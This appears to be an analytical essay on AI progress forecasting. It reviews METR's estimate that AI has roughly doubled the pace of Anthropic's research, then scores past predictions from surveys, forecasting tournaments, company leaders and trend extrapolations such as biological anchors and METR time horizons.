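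METR's central estimate of a doubled pace draws partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most fit the data about equally well.

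When METR included models from all developers in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the true acceleration is smaller. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, although other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

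Readers can't check the 80% figure or the finding about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted the algorithmic progress estimates, key intermediate measures and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The doubled pace is better supported than its explanation, because the benchmark analysis is public.

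Anthropic was more cautious in its public report in August, where it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from a private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

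The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. It may be the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. On the public index, each company has sped up once. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

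This is a serious objection, and the public data don't refute it. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should now follow a steeper straight line, as OpenAI's did. If AI research labour is the cause, the line should keep bending upward, and OpenAI, which also uses coding agents heavily, should speed up again.

Anthropic's unreleased models give METR some evidence that the change in the growth rate will last, though they don't identify its cause. The internal models released to staff since Claude Mythos don't fit the view that Mythos was a single step up and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue for that view from the public models alone. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point.

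Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has sped up research but puts its share of the acceleration below half once experimental compute is taken into account. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains models, but companies also use compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to buy more experimental compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, tripling the pace of software progress would take 7.4 times as much labour if compute stayed the same, but 4.2 times as much if experimental compute doubled.

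### From a doubled pace to tenfold research labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Doubling the total growth rate would then require algorithms to contribute three times as much as before if each used to contribute half of the growth. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

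Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. With no extra compute, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to make up the difference. After several months of faster progress, AI might need to speed researchers up about tenfold, which Cotra describes as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams are less productive per person.

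The result is very sensitive to METR's starting estimate. The next table uses Cotra's method, with training compute contributing half of the original growth and no adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
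| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, so the labour speed-up could be anywhere from under 3 times to 25 times. Extra experimental compute would reduce the labour speed-up further, as in Tadepalli's argument.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about 12-fold. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculation, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The amount of code produced is also a poor guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa argued in July that eight times as much code plausibly meant AI had sped up researchers more than twofold, and one version of Kwa's calculation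 gave 2.3 to 2.7. Others at METR disagreed because the extra code might be wordier or less useful than what people wrote before.

Cotra's naive extrapolation of today's acceleration reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes that the acceleration compounds because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. A simplified calculation gives the same timescale. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its pace doubles again whenever AI advances by as much as it once did in a year. The next such advance takes six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. This growth is hyperbolic, so all of these advances together fit within a year, however many there are.

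If each advance raised the pace by 25% instead of doubling it, the same calculation would give two and a half years. METR's public estimate can't distinguish between these cases, because it compares the average pace over one year with the average pace before that year. To distinguish them, a forecaster would need to know how much faster progress was at the end of that year than at the beginning.

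### Whether the feedback loop keeps accelerating

Even if AI research is fully automated sooner than expected, progress may not keep accelerating afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds METR's evidence clear that AI is already better at AI research than expected and is improving faster, so full automation is probably closer. Davidson is much less certain about an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps speeding up until it produces superintelligence.

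Such an explosion requires a loop that accelerates even if compute stays fixed. More capable AI must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort, and that effort must produce more capable AI. Davidson thinks recent progress is good evidence that more capable AI supplies more labour, since a moderate rise on the capabilities index came with a large rise in labour.

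Compute could limit how much extra labour adds to research effort. Researchers with ten times as many ideas can't test them ten times as fast if they have the same number of chips. On the strongest version of this view, more labour makes hardly any difference unless compute also grows faster. Davidson considers that version refuted because labour has already sped up progress without a matching acceleration in compute, though Tadepalli would question whether experimental compute stayed on trend. It is still plausible that a bottleneck will appear later. It is also plausible that progress depends on methods that work only in ever larger training runs, although METR found no bottlenecks ahead, which is some evidence against this.

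Reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while, so each unit of effort improved capability more. Davidson sees this as slight evidence for a stronger feedback loop between capability and effort. Someone who attributes less of the recent acceleration to AI labour should attribute more of it to these higher returns to effort, because something must have caused it.

In the version of their model that includes researchers, Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates that labour has a weight of about 0.67 in research at OpenAI and compute 0.33, and λ/β is again 0.95. If compute stays fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency multiplies research labour by more than 2^(1/(0.67 × 0.95)), or about three. With a smaller increase, ideas get harder to find faster than the extra labour can compensate, and progress slows.

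Anthropic's polls allow a very rough comparison. In March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and by October the average speed-up was about twelvefold. Labour may therefore have tripled in seven months. Efficiency would have doubled about once in that time at its old pace of 3.5-fold a year, or about three times if algorithmic progress was three times as fast. At best, that puts the loop right at the threshold. The comparison is inconclusive because the polls asked different questions and compute was growing throughout. It is consistent, though, with Davidson's judgement that the loop could be above or below the threshold.

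Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without a feedback loop that keeps accelerating it. On a logarithmic chart, that would be another steeper straight line, starting whenever automation arrives.

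## How experts, forecasters and company leaders have fared

Forecasting whether AI will keep speeding up its own development depends partly on judgement, because data alone isn't enough to settle the question. Researchers, experienced forecasters and company leaders have been predicting AI progress for years, and many of the dates they gave have now passed.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, about a fifth of those contacted. The researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

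In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the survey answers in 2023 and at first found them astonishingly accurate. Alexander counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later. The only one outside the respondents' 90% range was beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still hadn't done. The median forecast for AI writing a high school history essay was 2023, which matched the year Alexander assigned.

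The essay forecast looks less impressive in the survey's published results, which put it at 2026. Grace and colleagues combined answers to two types of question to get that date. One asked in which year an event would reach a given probability, such as 50%, and the other asked how likely it would be by a given year. Wording mattered even more for human-level AI. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but when asked about every occupation, they put the 50% point 122 years away. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

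AI advanced faster in language and programming than the 2016 respondents expected, and more slowly in games and robotics, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog where Ajeya Cotra writes about AI.

Grace's team repeated the survey in mid-2022 with mostly new respondents, and this time the forecast dates were much too late. When Alexander graded the forecasts a year later, AI had reached nine milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, accounted for five of the nine, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. AI had reached some of the others before the survey began. For example, respondents thought AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the judges decided it had met that standard in 2019.

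The count of nine early milestones and no late ones overstates the bias, because the earliest median forecast for any milestone was 2024 and so none could be late in 2023. The respondents' stated ranges are a fairer test. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance. If the ranges had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived that early. The forecasts still clearly failed, though the five milestones met by ChatGPT are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

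Between the two surveys, the median milestone moved three years further into the future, although only six years had passed. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a delay that sounded reasonable for an easy, medium or hard problem. Someone who always says "seven years" would have been right about AI essays in 2016 without any foresight, but badly wrong in 2022.

The 2016 survey's largest error became visible only after 2023. Its median forecast for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, and the 2022 survey moved that only to 2037. By August 2026, AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated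 it* (2026), the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, was still about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

### Forecasting contests

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on two difficult tests, MMLU and MATH, a year ahead. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and MATH has problems from high school mathematics competitions.

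The superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, they expected a rise from about 7% to 13% and considered anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH had been lower than theirs.

Percentage scores tend to rise fastest in the middle of their range, which explains only part of these misses. In log-odds, which adjust for this, the MATH score still rose nearly four times as much as the superforecasters expected, and the MMLU score nearly twice as much.

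Steinhardt did much better the following year. The July 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU, both fairly close to the middle.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, was larger, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. They forecast threats to humanity and answered shorter-term questions whose outcomes would show who was accurate. The table gives the average probabilities they assigned to four AI results that came about, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

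| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts assigned these results two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but even they thought an olympiad gold so soon was very unlikely. AI reached that standard years before most participants expected.

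Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. The typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules suited many of the questions, which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

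AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis that compared forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus with a simple statistical rule, using 1,373 yes-or-no questions. The site's forecasts beat the rule by an average of 1.25 points over all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. However, 56 is a small sample, and the AI questions may just have been more difficult.

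### The expert panel and Todd's review

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel every month. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The first full report on the panel is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

One of the first questions was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one about a year after that forecast.

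In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups, including his own, with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
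| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most panellists: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that only company leaders were too optimistic.

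The table supports the first part of that conclusion, but some forecasts missed by much more than others. The benchmark forecasts were far too low, while the forecast for AI's use at work was off by less than two percentage points. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output. "Almost everyone underestimated it" is a fair summary for tests and revenue, but not for the wider economy.

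### The forecasts for 2025

One group of forecasters did come close. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
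| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

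The first and fifth rows have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The overall FrontierMath median was nearly perfect largely because it includes forecasts made after that announcement, the biggest surprise of the period. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates the answers from before and after the announcement. The earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was so low that o3's score had already exceeded it by the end of 2024.

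Some respondents expected slow progress on Cybench because the tasks were hard, and they didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores might attract scrutiny. The second group misjudged what companies would report, which doesn't show that they underestimated the technology.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from $4.7 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold from the December total. The outdated starting figure and the low growth estimate each account for about half of the error.

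These respondents weren't typical experts. The organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Those who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey as those who expected it later.

Cotra came third of the 421 despite overestimating scores on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, for which Cotra made a forecast about a week before o3's result. Cotra also expected revenue of about $17 billion, a forecast that Planned Obsolescence calls a complete failure.

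In 2026, Cotra underestimated AI progress. In January, Cotra expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% by the end of the year and a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The actual scores were 94% by September and 174 in November. By August, Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. A careful forecaster had overestimated benchmark progress one year and underestimated it the next, which suggests that the pace is hard to predict even a year ahead.

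### Company leaders

In late 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That didn't happen. In January 2026, Cotra was fairly sure that AI still couldn't play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old or organise a child's birthday party.

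It is too early to judge other predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman expected artificial general intelligence before Donald Trump's presidency ends in January 2029.

Leaders have a poor record on a small website that grades well-known predictions. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 predictions. Five had resolved, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. The four misses were Musk's guess, Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by then, and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's belief that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

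Todd judges the company leaders' forecasts much more favorably. He thinks someone who heard them say something would happen in six months, and assumed it would take six to 18 months, would have done pretty well.

The two verdicts are compatible because the website counts a prediction that comes true a month late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, while Todd looks at the length of the delay. A six-month prediction that takes 18 months is off by a factor of three. The researchers who answered the December 2024 survey expected to wait about 29 years for the kind of mathematical result that OpenAI published after 21 months, so they were off by a factor of about 17.

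Leaders have an advantage because they see their companies' models before the public does. They also have products to sell and money to raise, so they have a reason to promise too much. Todd's rule of thumb is a sensible way to use their predictions over short periods, but nobody can yet test it on their claims about the 2030s. It also works poorly for claims as vague as Musk's. It would extend his deadline to around late 2027, but people could still disagree then about what "more intelligent than any person" means.

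### Which forecasts get scored

Most long-range forecasts haven't resolved, and the ones that have aren't a random sample. Only 38 of the 172 tournament questions had known answers when the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed them, and the next group resolves in 2030. If a forecaster predicts an event for 2040, a reviewer in 2026 can find that the date was too late, but can't yet find that it was too early. Early reviews of distant dates therefore make forecasters look too cautious. Forecasts of what will happen by a fixed date, like the end of 2025, don't have this problem because reviewers can see errors in either direction once the date passes.

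Reviewers can also score some kinds of progress more easily than others. Cotra chose ten tasks for 2026 partly because they were easy to specify, and Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. One of the hard tasks was to organise a wedding for 100 guests, with a venue, caterers and a seating plan. By August AI was nowhere near doing that, although it had solved every problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad.

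Hindsight can affect the verdicts too. Cotra had given about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI then produced the mathematics, but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra considered the prediction "beaten in spirit" because it had been made with the mathematics in mind. That is a reasonable reading, but someone who had bet against AI writing such a paper could fairly object. The birthday party was even harder to judge. The two AI models that helped with the grading gave different answers on whether AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it.

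Predictions about public statements require less interpretation to check. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the journalist Kevin Roose predicted a company would *claim* to have built artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027. A reviewer can check that in press releases, but such a claim may reveal more about a company's marketing than about its AI.

Even the meaning of a forecast can be unclear. The expert panel's first report gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. But the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% while giving rapid progress a zero probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers pointed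 out the mistake.

### Linear thinking or too little uncertainty

A common explanation for forecasts that underestimate AI progress is that people assume linear growth and can't imagine exponential growth. Todd partly supports this, saying he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

But the revenue forecasts for 2025 don't fit this explanation. Many respondents multiplied revenue by two or three, as someone who expects exponential growth would, but their factor was too small. Todd's other mistake was similar. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued.

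The tournament's forecasts for climate technology also don't fit the linear explanation, because people who couldn't imagine rapid growth wouldn't have overestimated it so much. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, or about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

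Some forecasters also rely on outdated knowledge of what AI can do. The 2022 survey's respondents gave future dates for things AI had already done. Carlini (2025) found the same problem among readers who predicted how AI would rank in programming contests by 2027. Some were confident that it would still rank in the bottom half, although the best model was probably already in the top half when they answered. If a measure of AI capability has doubled since a forecaster last checked it, the forecast will be half what it should be even if the growth rate is right.

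Carlini's main finding is that readers were overconfident. For each of 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On the programming question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them, so at least half of the readers must be wrong, when only a tenth should be. Readers were consistently overconfident across the questions, whether they expected AI to take everyone's job or thought it was a fad.

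Overconfidence alone should make benchmark forecasts too high about as often as too low, but more of them were too low. This imbalance is good evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate progress, though weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. A single advance can raise scores on dozens of tests at once, as ChatGPT and o3 did, so many low forecasts may reflect only a few independent surprises.

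Even forecasters who avoid linear thinking face a lot of uncertainty. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have predicted FrontierMath scores by extending that year's progress in log-odds. The forecast for September 2026 would have been about 55% if they started from o3's 24% in December 2024, but about 91% if they started from the 2% score from a few weeks earlier.

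## How forecasts made by extending trends have fared

Extending a trend requires less judgement than guessing a number, but the forecaster still has to choose a measure, a growth rate and a kind of curve. Most AI extrapolations made since 2020 that can now be checked used the wrong growth rate, usually one that was too low.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report estimating when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People call it the "biological anchors" report because Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take. The lowest anchor, called the human lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs while a person grows into a skilled adult. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second,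 that comes to about 10²⁴ operations over about 10⁹ seconds (some 30 years). The highest anchor, evolution, is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra put most weight on anchors in between, which start from a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain and estimate how much training it would need.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford, given the price of computing, their budgets and the efficiency of their algorithms. Transformative AI becomes possible once the affordable amount exceeds the required amount. The required amount is very uncertain, so the forecast dates varied widely, with a median of about 2050.

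Nobody can yet score the date Cotra forecast, but the growth rates behind it can be checked. A 2026 post-mortem found most of the model roughly right and attributed its error to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. When Cotra wrote the report, only one real study had measured that rate. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years.

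Training becomes 16 times more efficient over ten years if the compute it requires halves every two and a half years, and about 180 times more efficient if that compute halves every 16 months. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate of a 3.5-fold gain per year gives about 280,000-fold over the same period, and the bottom of their interval, 1.9-fold per year, gives about 600-fold. Cotra's forecast would therefore probably have been too late even with the 16-month halving time from the only study available.

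Some readers of the post-mortem suspected that social pressure had largely determined the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted other parameters to keep the date socially acceptable. They pointed to her 2022 update, which moved the median to about 2040. Cotra listed about five changes to the model and attributed them mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. The reply was that Cotra had little freedom to choose a different rate because there was only one study to use. Both points can be true, since the model had many other inputs to adjust, which makes it closer to an expert's judgement than its equations make it appear.

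Cotra's expectations have since moved much further. In January 2026, Cotra estimated a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of that year.

### METR's seven-month trend

The trend METR published in March 2025 is easier to score because it gives a number for every date. When METR announced it, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a 50% time horizon of about an hour. The table projects forward from that hour using METR's headline doubling time of seven months and its more tentative estimate of four months.

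| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | About 12 hours, or 7.2 without public tasks |
| November 2026 | 8 hours | 37 hours | About a working week (40 hours) |

By February 2026 the headline trend was too low by a factor of almost four. It would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, more than a year late. METR's change of task suite explains little of the error. According to METR, most of the January re-estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but raising the forecast by the same proportion gives only 4.8 hours, still below the 5.3-hour lower bound of the interval for Opus 4.6.

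The November figure is less exact. It comes from news coverage of the results that Kinniment and colleagues published, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. But even if the figure is twice the true value, the true value would be 20 hours, which is still two and a half times the seven-month trend's forecast.

The forecast was right that growth would stay roughly exponential but wrong about the rate. The four-month trend line did remarkably well, but it was based on so few models that few people had good reason to trust it at the time. GPT-5 was slightly closer to that line than to the official one, yet many people took it as a sign of slower progress. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes, Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat,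 but not much, faster than the historical rate. By METR's main estimate, a model passed eight hours six months later.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The forecast was a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one.

Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In early March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that their time horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

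If the November figure is about 40 hours, the January median of 24 hours was too low by a factor of 1.7, which is less than three months of growth, and the result was at the edge of Cotra's 80th percentile. The March guess looks too high, since 40 hours in late November would grow to only about 50 by the end of December. But Naam's conversion from Epoch AI's index implies a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours as early as September, which would make the March guess right. Scores for forecasts of a level are less reliable than scores for forecasts of a growth rate, because the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3 in either direction, is larger than the gap between 24 hours and 40.

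The January error came from the slope, because Cotra had the faster trend in view but moved only part of the way towards it.

Cotra also came to doubt the measure. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project is much easier, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If most long projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others doing it. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because dividing a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

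A colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. The two measures are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours. For longer tasks, the time one person needs could grow much faster than the time a team needs, so METR's time horizon could rise sharply without an equal increase in what AI can do.

METR's own staff were also cautious in an informal poll in late 2025, when the best published horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 10 gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Both forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting something like the same metric, which respondents thought only about 60% likely.

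The horizon seems to have passed both thresholds, although it is debatable whether the new suite still measures the same thing. Going from 2.7 hours at the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 to 32 hours by the end of 2026 takes about 3.6 doublings in nearly 13.5 months, or one every 3.8 months. The staff therefore gave less than a one-in-three chance to roughly the pace METR later measured. The starting point was also out of date. Opus 4.5, with a horizon of nearly five hours, was already public or about to be, and from there one doubling every 4.8 months would have been enough to pass 32 hours.

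The January post *METR Time Horizons* started from the correct recent pace, a doubling every 3.5 months, and gave a best guess that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. In the slowdown it charts, the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. If the rate had fallen steadily through the year, the horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's five hours to about 32 hours by METR's November update. With no slowdown, it would have reached about 51 hours. The result was about 40 hours, which is between the two and so doesn't show whether growth slowed. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is better evidence against a slowdown, but it is an average over a longer period and might not reveal one that began recently. The forecast also allows for the slowdown to come in 2027.

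Another forecast in the same post failed more clearly. It estimated that AI companies would do research about twice as fast once models had horizons of around six months, which would happen in early 2028 if horizons kept growing at the fast pace. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 put the overall pace of research at about double when horizons were nearer to a week (about 1/25 of six months' work). The post was about right on how fast horizons would grow, but it underestimated how much models with a given horizon would speed up research.

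### AI 2027 behind schedule, then ahead

The *AI 2027* scenario was published with a graph of 80% time horizons that bends upward, and within months people were checking new models against it. In August 2025 tdo posted METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. A reader replied that the graph's curve reached four hours by the end of the year and called the result strong evidence against the curve. To reach four hours by then, the horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in under five months.

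Opus 4.5, which METR added in December, had a 50% horizon of just under five hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 27 minutes, barely longer than GPT-5's. The scenario's forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 was also too high. The best score was about 75% at that point and still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

But the graph followed the scenario, in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, sooner than its authors' median forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic's central curve rose much more slowly, with a first doubling that took 4.5 months. It gives an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for August 2025, so GPT-5 was only about a month behind. For November 2026 it gives about 12 hours. If METR's 50% horizon was about 40 hours by then, the 80% horizon was roughly 7 to 10 hours at the usual ratio of four to six between the two, or under 4 hours at Opus 4.5's ratio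 of almost 11.

The central forecast was therefore close for August 2025 but too high for November 2026, by a factor of between 1.2 and 3. The better-known graph was badly wrong by the end of 2025. Even a close match wouldn't confirm that doubling times are shrinking, because a constant doubling time of about 3.6 months would also give 12 hours.

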